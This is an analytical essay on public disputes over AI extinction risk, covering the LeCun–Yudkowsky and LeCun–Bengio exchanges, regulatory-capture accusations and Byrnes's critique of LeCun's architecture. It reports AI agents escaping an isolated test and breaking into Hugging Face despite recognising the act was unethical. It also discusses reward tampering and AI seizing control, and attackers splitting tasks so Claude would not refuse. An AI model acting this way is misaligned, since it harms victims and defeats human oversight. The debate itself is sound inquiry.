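On April 2, less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, LeCun wrote in a post that DailyAI reproduced that the only reason people were "hyperventilating about AI risk" was the myth of the hard take-off. He described this as the idea that humanity is doomed the minute someone turns on a superintelligent system, and called it "preposterously stupid". The hard take-off was not the only reason for concern, because it is the fastest version of the intelligence explosion, which plays little part in Carlsmith's argument.

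Later that month LeCun argued with Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz (2023) published the exchange, with hostile comments, in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*. LeCun compared superintelligent machines to corporations, which can do far more than any individual and which society controls through corporate law. Yudkowsky replied that people's intelligence combines poorly, and doubted that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann in every dimension. If he is right, controlling corporations has given humanity little practice at controlling something smarter than any person.

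Yudkowsky also pointed out that the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat a worldwide team. One of Mowshowitz's readers answered that chess allows one move at a time, whereas in an economy or an army more people can do more things. Both are right about different kinds of work. A group achieves roughly the sum of its members' efforts when a job splits into parts, but does about as well as its best member when the job needs a single insight. Corporations are therefore a fair model for a million ordinary AI workers, but not for an AI that finds a loophole nobody else would.

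Mowshowitz also cited the East India Company, which raised armies and ruled a large part of the world's population. The precedent is awkward for LeCun, although the British government took India from the company about a century after its conquests began.

LeCun then accused Yudkowsky of frightening teenagers, and Yudkowsky replied that LeCun's employer, Facebook, had contributed to many cases of teenage depression. Yudkowsky has no PhD, and LeCun also wrote that doing a PhD and getting work through peer review is how scientists learn not to delude themselves.

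Neither man conceded anything. Mowshowitz called LeCun's position "Obvious Nonsense", accused him of bad faith and promised not to cover him again unless his views or his importance changed substantially. LeCun had written that, at worst, engineers would fail to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them". One reader interpreted this more charitably, as meaning that people would see the threat and stop, not that there was no threat. On that reading, LeCun and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much warning people would get and whether companies such as Meta would hold back.

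In the same month, LeCun told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Facebook that he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson answered that Bengio had signed the pause letter and that Hinton had called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. LeCun replied that this was different from fearing a "Yuddite-style" hard take-off. By the end of May, Hinton had left Google, and he and Bengio, both of whom LeCun had known for decades, had signed the extinction statement.

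### Charges of lobbying, October 2023

On October 29, 2023, three days before the British government opened an international summit on AI safety, LeCun wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying". He said that under the rules they wanted, open-source AI would be "regulated out of existence" and a few companies would control the technology. Meta, LeCun's employer, released its Llama models as open models, which anyone can download and modify.

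Hassabis answered on the Tuesday, in an interview covered in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He denied seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He listed three kinds of risk: present harms such as deepfakes, misuse by bad actors, and the long-term problem of keeping very capable AI under control. He wanted to discuss them early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". His account of the risks did not resolve the charge about lobbying. His company was advising the British government ahead of the summit, but a company would do that whether or not it was sincere.

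Ng made a similar charge that week, telling The Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they wanted to be rid of open-source rivals. He called licensing AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). Elon Musk replied that the danger came from computer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage".

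Hinton wrote that Ng was alleging a "big-tech conspiracy". As counterevidence, he said that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. This is a good answer to the claim that every warning serves a large company, but Ng had not made that claim. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in The Batch the same month, Ng wrote that he did not doubt that many worried people were sincere.

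LeCun accounted for Hinton's data point by telling him that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research, as quoted in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", because both groups supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists from conviction. But if Hinton is acting from conviction, his motives are no reason to discount what he says, and a skeptic has to answer his arguments.

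LeCun also withdrew part of the charge against the executives. "Lying is a big word that I haven't used," he wrote in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*. He thought some of them were genuinely worried but wrong, and that a superiority complex led them to trust only themselves with AI. The episode ended amicably. Ng posted a photograph of himself at Hinton's retirement party, and LeCun posted one with Hinton and Bengio, adding that people can disagree about important things and still be good friends.

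The brief truce ended in late November, when Hinton, LeCun, Ng and Tegmark argued on X about regulation and about whether deep learning systems understand anything. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus wrote that Hinton had only an intuition about understanding and LeCun only a hope that everything would turn out all right. Cédric O, a former French minister who by then worked for the French AI company Mistral, joined in against Tegmark. Marcus thought O had arguably reversed his position on regulation.

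### The regulatory capture argument

Ng and LeCun never set out their argument step by step, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. Some AI companies would profit from rules, such as licenses for large models, that burden their competitors or put an end to open models.
2. Fear of extinction makes governments more willing to adopt such rules.
3. Those companies spread the fear at least partly for that reason.
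4. A world in which a few companies control AI is a worse prospect than the danger the rules are meant to prevent.

They conclude that governments should reject the rules and that the public should discount the warnings.

The first premise is plausible. A rule that costs $10 million a year to comply with would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that takes in $10 billion, and half the revenue of one that takes in $20 million. Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most powerful models. The second premise is also plausible, since frightened legislators ask for rules. The third would make sense, but there is little other evidence for it, and LeCun's remark about genuine worry counts against it. The fourth assumes that the risk of extinction is small, so nobody can use the argument to show that it is.

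None of the premises says anything about whether people could control a superintelligence. The most the argument can do is remove a reason for believing the warnings. By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears a warning should multiply the odds that the danger is real by

P(warning | danger is real) / P(warning | danger is not real).

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real. A chief executive with something to gain might issue a warning 80 percent of the time if the danger is real and 60 percent of the time if it isn't. That warning raises the listener's estimate only to about 6.6 percent. A retired professor with less to gain might warn 60 percent of the time if the danger is real and 20 percent if it isn't, because sincere experts make mistakes. That warning raises the estimate to about 14 percent. If an executive would be equally likely to give the warning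 either way, the estimate stays at 5 percent. The listener would need some other reason to lower it.

In his October 2024 letter in The Batch, after listing the incentives for alarm, Ng wrote that any specific person's motives are hard to guess and that "arguments based on substantive issues ultimately carry the most weight". He listed the wish to stay consistent with one's earlier statements as one cause of alarmism. The same wish would also help explain why people who have called the risk science fiction for ten years still do.

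Most heads of the largest technology companies have played down the danger of AI, which does not fit the simplest version of the charge, in which "Big Tech" promotes fear of extinction. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI showing up. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called such fears "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Google, OpenAI and Meta also opposed California's SB 1047, although it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Meta's opposition is consistent with the capture argument, since the bill worried developers of open models. Google's and OpenAI's opposition is harder to explain if they were trying to use safety rules against smaller rivals.

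Altman's record can be read as evidence for or against the claim that he invented the danger to protect his business. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In late 2023 he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". If he had been inventing the danger, his warnings would more likely have started mild and become stronger as the business grew. A cynic could answer that fear of AI attracted money and staff when OpenAI was small, and became a liability once regulators were listening.

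LeCun's version of the charge is narrower and holds up against most of this. He accused three companies that sell closed models and compete directly with open ones, so Bezos's lack of concern does not defend Amodei. But the same test applies to LeCun, although a commercial interest would not make him wrong either. He spent those years at Meta, the company with the most to lose from restrictions on open models. When he dismissed the danger as "complete B.S.", the headline of PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us* described this as the attitude to expect from a company with so much at stake. The journalist Cade Metz has written that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, with LeCun present, to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that Facebook's AI would do harm.

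### Anthropic's report on AI-run cyberattacks, November 2025

Two years later LeCun made the same charge about a public report. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on November 13, 2025, described how attackers had used the company's model, Claude, to break into computer systems with little human help. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group backed by the Chinese state. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

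US Senator Chris Murphy responded that "This is going to destroy us - sooner than we think" unless regulation became a national priority (Hashim, *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on*). LeCun told Murphy, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He added that they were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*). He also shared a post by commentator Arnaud Bertrand, who had asked Claude to look for evidence in Anthropic's report.

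Security researchers had their own reasons to agree that Anthropic's report was "dubious". Reports of this kind normally list internet addresses, file signatures and other traces so that other organizations can search their networks for the same attackers, but Anthropic's listed none. One consultant rated it "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The attackers had also relied on ordinary open-source hacking tools and had split the work into small pieces so that Claude would not refuse it.

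These are good reasons to give the report less weight, but they show only that outsiders could not verify the attack, which may still have happened. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published a report on suspected Chinese hackers who used LLMs, and that report did include the technical traces. A security firm benefits from publicizing hackers but has little to gain from outlawing open models.

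The charge about motive also fits poorly with the attackers' use of a closed model. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate committee that a company that controls its model can monitor how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do, and that nobody can do this once the model is openly released. The 2025 attack partly supports his argument, since Anthropic noticed the misuse and stopped it, but keeping the model closed did not prevent the intrusions. LeCun could have made that last point against Amodei without mentioning anyone's motives.

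The exchange between Murphy and LeCun ended there. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. LeCun repeated the charge in November 2026, writing that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 to make open models illegal and stay in control. Anthropic says it never sought a ban, according to Faisal's *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Forlini reported, LeCun had called Amodei "deluded", a word that suggests Amodei believes what he says.

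LeCun's example of GPT-2 has some merit. OpenAI, where Amodei was then vice president of research, held back the full version of the language model in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) cites a test by Cornell researchers in which the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for a version half its size that OpenAI had already released. Holding back the larger model therefore achieved little. But a score of 6.72 means the smaller model's text was already fairly believable, which was the original worry.

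### From arguments to motives

Skeptics and proponents made the same kinds of move in these exchanges.

| Move | Skeptics | Proponents and their allies |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | LeCun: engineers will not deploy what they cannot make safe | Yudkowsky: many people do not add up to one genius |
| Credentials | LeCun: a PhD and peer review protect against self-delusion | Aaronson: Bengio and Hinton take the danger seriously |
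| Motive | LeCun: AI companies want to eliminate open models | Mowshowitz's readers: LeCun's salary depends on not understanding |
| Ridicule | LeCun: "Yuddite" | Mowshowitz: "Obvious Nonsense" |

Many posts make several kinds of claim at once. LeCun called people who expect an AI catastrophe "apocalyptic cults" and said that "wealthy-yet-terrified donors" paid for their influence on governments, according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. This differs from the regulatory capture argument, in which executives profit from other people's belief in the danger, because the donors he describes believe in it themselves. Both theories could be true of different people, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The same posts also included the argument that hopeless people stop looking for solutions.

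Arguments about the technology continued after 2023, but accusations about motives made up a larger share of the disputes, possibly because appeals to credentials had stopped working. LeCun once called it a "simple fact" that the people terrified of human-level AI are rarely those who build AI models. That claim became hard to defend after Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement. A skeptic who wants to discount warnings from plainly competent people without discussing their argument has to question their motives.

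Politics probably mattered more. The charges came in bursts around the British summit, the AI Act, SB 1047 and Murphy's call for regulation, when governments were considering rules that would make some companies richer and others poorer. It is reasonable to ask who benefits from a rule, but the answer doesn't show whether the risk is real. By contrast, no law depended on whether general intelligence exists when LeCun and Hassabis quarreled over it in December 2025, and they argued about brains and computation. Observers also sorted the participants into camps. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes a "doomsayer faction" and its opponents, the reformers, who are concerned with harms that are already happening.

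A handful of famous quarrels can't establish how the wider discussion changed, because people remember the sharpest posts. Suppose that a researcher writes 90 posts that make arguments and 10 that insult somebody, and that readers share each insult 20 times as often. Insults then make up

(10 × 20) / (10 × 20 + 90) ≈ 69 percent

of the shared copies, although they were a tenth of what the researcher wrote. The psychologist William Brady and colleagues found something similar, on a smaller scale, in a 2017 study of tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional went with about 20 percent more retweets. Later work on other data found a less consistent effect, and the topic was not AI.

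Posts are also a poor guide to what their writers would concede in private. One of Mowshowitz's readers guessed that LeCun wrote with Meta's personnel department in mind and might avoid granting a fair point for that reason. Another replied that LeCun could have kept quiet. Neither reader could know his motives, but conceding a point to Yudkowsky in front of both men's followers would have been difficult either way.

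Posts are more useful for establishing what somebody claimed on a particular day, such as LeCun's belief in April 2023 that Bengio and Hinton did not expect AI to kill everyone. Dates still need checking, because posts can share old material. The video of Amodei that provoked LeCun in November 2026 was from the July 2023 hearing.

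## Point-by-point written replies to the skeptics

Bengio has twice answered the skeptics' objections at length, one at a time. In June 2023 he posted an FAQ, in which he wrote 22 questions from the viewpoint of someone who sees no need to worry, then answered them. He wanted to clarify the arguments for himself because "I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". In July 2024, after many debates with "my friend Yann LeCun", he went through 13 objections in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*.

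Hinton has mostly answered the skeptics in interviews. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) also lists him and Bengio as its first two authors. Another of its authors, the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, did his doctorate under Ng.

### Dangerous AI is decades away

Bengio presents a strong version of this objection through an imaginary skeptic, who points out that researchers often climb toward what looks like the summit, only to find another mountain behind it. Mitchell's account of failed predictions supports the skeptic.

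The two sides did not always disagree about timing. When LeCun said that any AI apocalypse was at least a few decades off, Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that this was probably right and that he and Bostrom had always said so.

Bengio replies that superhuman AI now looks closer than it did and that governments are slow. He wrote that he "used to think exactly like this", but that because of ChatGPT and GPT-4 he had shortened his estimate of when it would arrive from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. If laws and treaties take ten years to set up, and every year in the range is equally likely, the chance that the AI arrives first is zero under the old estimate and one in three under the new one.

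He called the new range a 95 percent confidence interval, which leaves at most a 5 percent chance that superhuman AI arrives after 2043. That is high confidence given the humility he recommends, and by 2024 he accepted that progress could stall for decades. But his argument doesn't need the narrow range. If there is a 50 percent chance that superhuman AI takes more than 20 years, and the rest is spread evenly over years 5 to 20, the chance that it arrives before the laws do is about 17 percent.

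Hinton had a different reason for changing his mind. In a recording included in Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation* (2023), he says he had always assumed the brain was better than computer models, then suddenly realized the models might already be better. Copies of a digital model can exchange trillions of learned values, while people pass on a few bits a second by talking. This helps explain how AI might overtake people, but not when.

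In 2024, Bengio complained about people who talk as though AI will stay at its current level forever. This rebuttal succeeds against LeCun, largely because LeCun had already accepted its premise that AI will advance. Bengio told the US Senate in 2023 that he, Hinton and LeCun all expected human-level AI within a few years to a few decades. Yet at a press event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what people already know, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026).

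### AI will have no will of its own

In June 2023 LeCun told the BBC that fear of an AI takeover is "a projection of human nature on machines", as TechSpot reported. Bengio answers with instrumental convergence, the argument behind Russell's coffee robot, and adds two other ways a machine could come to value its own survival.

Two things could lead an AI to try to take control from people. One is that somebody gives it that goal. Bengio thinks a small minority of people would welcome AI rulers, perhaps because they value intelligence more than humanity. The other is reward tampering, in which a system that learns from rewards might take control of whatever delivers them. It would then have to stop people from taking that control back.

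The argument about a human giving the machine its goal is the harder one for LeCun to answer, because it requires no theory of how machines develop goals. He can reply that responsible engineers would not do this, but it takes only one irresponsible person with access to a powerful system. However, the argument does not support the claim LeCun was denying, that a machine would turn on people without anyone wanting it to. It describes misuse, which LeCun says better AI will stop.

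### Engineers will make it safe, as they did jet engines

LeCun has compared AI to cars and airplanes many times, including before the Munk Debate. In 2023 slides quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he wrote that AI would become safe as those did, through "iterative refinement". In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on it without testing it. He added that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise.

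That is a fair reply to people who treat a list of imaginable disasters as evidence. But TIME's editors added a note about the toll of aviation's trial and error. Two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight in 1954 and killed 56 people. Investigators raised wreckage from the seabed, pressurized another Comet's cabin in a water tank until it split, and found metal fatigue. Engineers could learn from the crashes because the deaths were limited to the people on board. The tank test also relied on the cabin behaving as it would in flight, but a sufficiently capable AI system might behave better when engineers are watching.

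Bengio argues in his 2024 essay that engineers directly design only how a deep learning system learns, not what it does, so they can't inspect it as they would a physical structure. He imagines giving an AI a goal and a set of safety rules. If the goal is easy to reach within the rules, all goes well. If it is hard, the AI will search for a reading of the rules that satisfies their wording but not their intention, much as a company's lawyers do with tax law. Legislators can close a loophole after a company finds it, but people might not get many chances to fix the rules for a superintelligence.

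Bengio also answers LeCun's assurance that people won't build what they can't make safe. He points out that physicists went ahead with the first atomic bomb test in 1945, although some had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The example is weaker than it looks, because the physicists had done calculations that made this seem extremely unlikely.

The risk depends heavily on how suddenly AI improves. LeCun said in Seoul that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and take over. Bengio worries that somebody will find a better algorithm, run it on the huge computers that already exist, and get a large, sudden jump in ability. If LeCun is right, the early failures should be small enough to learn from, as the Hugging Face hack was. But OpenAI's agents escaped during an isolated test, the stage when LeCun expects engineers to find problems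 safely.

LeCun also said in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jets, as long as people set proper safety standards. Bengio has been asking for such standards since 2023.

### How LeCun's design works

LeCun's confidence in engineering rests partly on a particular design. He presented it in February 2022 in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* and in a longer position paper that year, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence".

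1. A *perception* module estimates the current state of the kitchen from cameras and other sensors. A *configurator* adjusts this module and the others to the task.
2. The planner, which LeCun calls the *actor*, proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The *world model* predicts the state that each action would lead to. It works with abstract descriptions and leaves out irrelevant detail. A driver, for example, has to predict other cars but not the leaves on the trees. LeCun (2026) recalled having tried for at least ten years to get systems to learn how the world works by predicting video.
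4. The *cost* module scores the predicted states, and a higher score is worse. One part, the *intrinsic cost*, is fixed. Engineers write it, and no amount of learning can change it. The other part, the *critic*, learns from experience to forecast the intrinsic cost further ahead.
5. The actor revises the plan until the total cost is as low as possible, carries out the first action, and starts again. A short-term memory keeps a record of states and costs, from which the critic learns.

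In simplified form, the actor chooses actions that minimize

IC(*s*₁) + IC(*s*₂) + … + IC(*s*ₙ) + V(*s*ₙ),

where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the predicted states, IC is the intrinsic cost and V is the critic's forecast of all the costs after that.

Guardrails are terms in the fixed part of the cost function. Suppose the robot can carry a hot pan straight past a child, which takes 60 seconds, or wait for the child to leave, which takes 90. If the only cost is 1 per second, it goes straight past. A guardrail that adds 1,000 for bringing a hot object near a person raises the cost of that plan to 1,060, so the robot waits. A user can't change this with a clever request, because the guardrail is not part of the request. But if the child is under the table and the system doesn't recognize a person there, the cost is 60 again and the robot goes straight past.

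Meta AI acknowledged that much of the design was still undefined, including how to train the critic.

### Byrnes's objection to the design

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, May 2023) collects every specific remark about the intrinsic cost in LeCun's position paper. The remarks fill less than a page. In them, LeCun suggests giving machines equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity, along with social drives such as enjoying human company and disliking human pain.

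Byrnes argued that selfish drives such as hunger and pain would make a capable machine seek control. A robot that dislikes a low battery and realizes people may not always recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Removing hunger and pain would not be enough, because a machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentive.

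The social drives are supposed to prevent this, but nobody knows how to write them as code. Byrnes had to guess what LeCun had in mind. Perhaps people would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on whether anyone nearby was happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would train a neural network on those scores, freeze it and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. A machine could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. Byrnes guessed that some failure of this kind was pretty likely, though not necessarily this exact one.

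He argues more generally that the design can fail in two places. The frozen scorer may misjudge situations unlike those that people labeled, and the critic may misjudge plans unlike anything the machine has tried. Planning makes both problems worse, because the actor searches for the plans that score best, including those that score well by mistake. If the critic wildly overrates one plan in a million, a machine that considers 1,000 plans has a 0.1 percent chance of finding one. A machine that considers three million has a 95 percent chance, and if it finds one, it will probably choose it.

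An obvious fix is to penalize unfamiliar plans. Byrnes saw some promise in this but thought the simplest versions would stop a machine from inventing anything. That matters much more for a robot that does science than for one that makes crêpes, so his critique applies most strongly to the powerful systems LeCun eventually hopes to build.

Byrnes anticipated the objection that every part of LeCun's paper is sketchy because it is a vision paper. He wrote that if somebody proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and covered the question of whether it would care about people in a few vague sentences, everyone would want that question settled before the work went on. His critique shows that the paper contains no solution, but it doesn't rule one out, and Byrnes thinks one probably exists because human brains sometimes produce kindness.

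LeCun does not appear to have answered, although Byrnes urged him to say whether he thought the problem was worth working on. One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's abstract descriptions, not raw video. Byrnes granted that this might reduce one problem but said it created others, because people can't easily label descriptions they don't understand, and the descriptions would keep changing while the cost stayed fixed. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, posted the same month, proposed changes to the architecture that might meet Byrnes's objections. Byrnes was still working on human-like social drives for AI in July 2026.

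LeCun later described the design as "safe by construction." That description is reasonable when users try to talk a machine out of its rules, but Byrnes's objection was about a machine that follows its rules and misjudges what they cover.

### Good AI will defeat bad AI

Before the Munk Debate, LeCun argued that well-meaning people outnumber criminals and have more money, so they will have more and better AI. Bengio accepts part of this. He thinks AI could help people detect new pathogens, stop fraud and defend computer networks. But the defenders would first need AI that reliably does what they want, and an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that. If Byrnes is right, LeCun's design can't yet produce such AI.

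Bengio also argues that outnumbering an attacker isn't enough when the attacker has the advantage. His main example is a biological weapon, which somebody can develop in secret and release all at once. An AI, unlike a human attacker, wouldn't have to fear dying from the disease. If infections double every four days and nobody changes their behavior, 1,000 cases become about a billion in 80 days. A friendly AI might design a vaccine on the first day, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it.

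The example shows that better AI might not be enough to stop an attacker, but it does not show that the attacker would win. People change their behavior during an epidemic, and they can stockpile protective equipment beforehand. Defenders may do better in computer security, since they can find and fix flaws in their own software before anyone attacks. LeCun's argument may therefore hold for only some kinds of attack, and one kind for which it fails could be enough for a catastrophe.

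### Open development is the best protection

LeCun told the BBC that keeping AI research "under lock and key" would be a huge mistake. He thinks open development lets millions of people find flaws and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. Bengio recounts in his FAQ that Hinton responded to arguments for openness by asking how people would feel about the open-source development of nuclear weapons. The comparison holds only if advanced AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, which LeCun denies.

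Bengio wrote in 2024 that openly releasing models was probably still doing more good than harm, because it let university researchers study safety. He worries about later models. Like Amodei, he warns that nobody can fix a model after its release, and he adds that users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. He would rather have elected governments than chief executives decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

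In the FAQ he suggested that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost as much. That holds only if the risk is small to begin with. If a million people have access and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something catastrophic, somebody almost certainly will. With 1,000 people the chance is about 1 percent, a 100-fold reduction rather than a 1,000-fold one.

Restricting access also concentrates power, and the rebuttal is least complete on this point. Tang (2026), in *A Critique of Yoshua Bengio's Case for AI Safety*, asks whether a closed, state-approved oligopoly would be any safer. Bengio shares the worry, and proposes that companies put outsiders on their boards and that neutral international organizations develop the most powerful systems. No such organization exists, so for now LeCun can reasonably compare open models with control by companies.

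### The probabilities are unscientific

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so every estimate of its probability is an opinion. Some skeptics add that proponents are making Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because disbelief risks an infinite loss, however unlikely God's existence is.

Bengio concedes that nobody can model this risk the way scientists model the climate. But he distinguishes between "unlikely" and "uncertain", and thinks people should investigate a danger that is broadly plausible when only its details are unclear. He also argues that the risk is far too high to compare to Pascal's wager, citing a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 percent.

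This last reply is partly circular, because the 5 percent is one of the opinions that the skeptic refuses to count. Someone who accepts Ng's figure of one in 10 million is not facing Pascal's wager either. Among about 8 billion people, that figure means 800 expected deaths over a century, which might justify some research but hardly a slowdown of the whole field. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Hubinger's estimate is a million times higher than Ng's, so people need some agreement about the number before they can use Bengio's appeal to caution to decide what to do.

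Bengio's FAQ has a more useful answer, which is a way to find out where two people disagree. He asks for the probabilities of four statements:

- **A:** within ten years, a midsize company will be able to afford superhuman AI.
- **B:** given A, somebody will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** given A, somebody will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
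- **D:** if B or C happens, existing defenses will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

With 50 percent for A, 80 for B, 50 for C and 90 for D, the risk is 4.5 percent. If LeCun persuades everyone that machines will always be obedient, C drops to zero, but the risk falls only to 4 percent because people can still misuse obedient machines. If he instead persuades them that defenses will work 99.9 percent of the time, the risk falls to about 1 in 2,200. On these numbers, LeCun's argument about defenses lowers the estimated risk far more than his argument that AI has no will of its own, though the two are connected because obedient AI would also make a better defender.

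### When the skeptic doesn't reply

LeCun, Ng and Mitchell do not seem to have published a point-by-point answer to either of Bengio's texts. Ng's Senate statement came closest, since it set out steps and probabilities, but he was replying to the extinction argument in general. LeCun's February 2026 post addressed only one claim. LeCun has heard the arguments in person many times, so he may have answered them in unrecorded conversations.

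The skeptics' public replies in 2026 were often about the people they disagreed with. LeCun told Forlini that many of those who work in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer at Berkeley, told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that superintelligence was "a science-fiction term", though not an absurd idea. He described the worried young employees of AI companies as naive, and said that many of them were not really engineers. Criticizing these employees does not answer Bengio or Hinton, whose work the companies depend on.

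When a skeptic doesn't reply, whoever writes the rebuttal has to supply both sides of the argument. Bengio worded all 22 questions himself, and his imaginary skeptic never objects to an answer. Byrnes was aware of the problem and wrote that LeCun might respond, "that's not what I meant", in which case Byrnes would revise his critique. The exchange about abstract descriptions shows how useful a reply can be, since one comment led Byrnes to restate his argument.

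Bengio asked readers to estimate four probabilities before and after reading, which would have measured persuasion better than the vote in Toronto did. He reported that going through the arguments had left him "even more convinced", but because he wrote the answers himself, this is weak evidence that they would persuade a skeptic.

Bengio's own history suggests that a rebuttal can persuade someone years after they read it. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that he already knew some of the safety arguments from books and conversations, but did not take them seriously until after ChatGPT appeared, when he thought about what might happen to his children and grandchild. In October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he admitted that he had long played down his colleagues' warnings, telling himself that the danger was remote and that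 others would fix it in time. He already understood the arguments when ChatGPT changed his mind about the timeline. LeCun knows the arguments too, but ChatGPT did not have that effect on him.

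## What the skeptics concede

LeCun, Ng and Mitchell reject the argument that AI threatens humanity with extinction, but all three agree that it can do serious harm. So does Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who has criticized LLMs for years. They differ in how much harm they concede and in why they think it falls short of an existential threat.

| Researcher | Harms granted | Human-level AI | Why the harm stops short |
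|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Misuse (2023); some lost jobs, control of information by a few companies (2026) | Certain eventually | Defenders will have better AI, and engineers will build in guardrails |
| Ng | Bias, false outputs, lost jobs, concentration of power (2023) | Not for many decades | Nobody has described a plausible path to extinction |
| Mitchell | Misuse, disinformation, bias, economic disruption (2023) | Decades or centuries away | Society is resilient, and AI adds no special power to destroy it |
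| Marcus | Disinformation, escalation to nuclear war (2023); concentration of power, deaths (2026) | Presumably, eventually | Nobody has explained how machines would kill everyone |

### How far each of them goes

Before the Munk Debate, LeCun told The Hub that misuse had been "a legitimate concern since the invention of technology", and that countermeasures were just as old. He also granted that making AI safe would be an arduous engineering project.

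LeCun concedes less about jobs. In *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (Axios, May 2026), he says that some jobs will disappear and new ones will replace them, and calls the idea that AI will erase 20 percent of jobs "ridiculously stupid". He points out that new technologies have historically taken about 15 years to deliver productivity gains, and sees no qualitative difference between AI and earlier tools. That may be true of current AI, but the machines LeCun expects to match humans in every domain could do the new jobs too.

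In his June 2023 letter *Existential Risk?*, Ng listed bias, inaccurate outputs, job displacement and concentration of power as real risks. He was more worried about jobs than Andreessen was, but otherwise praised Andreessen's essay. He weighed these harms against better healthcare, safer cars and cheaper goods, and judged AI's net effect to be hugely positive. In October 2026, he wrote in his introduction to *Halloween 2026*, an issue of The Batch, that AI's power gives his community "real problems to solve".

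The news pages of that issue go further than Ng's letter, describing how about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, recognized that the intrusion was unethical, "and forged ahead anyway". Byrnes had pointed out this gap between knowing and caring in reply to Mitchell. The Batch recommends better software engineering and safety practices, and opposes a pause.

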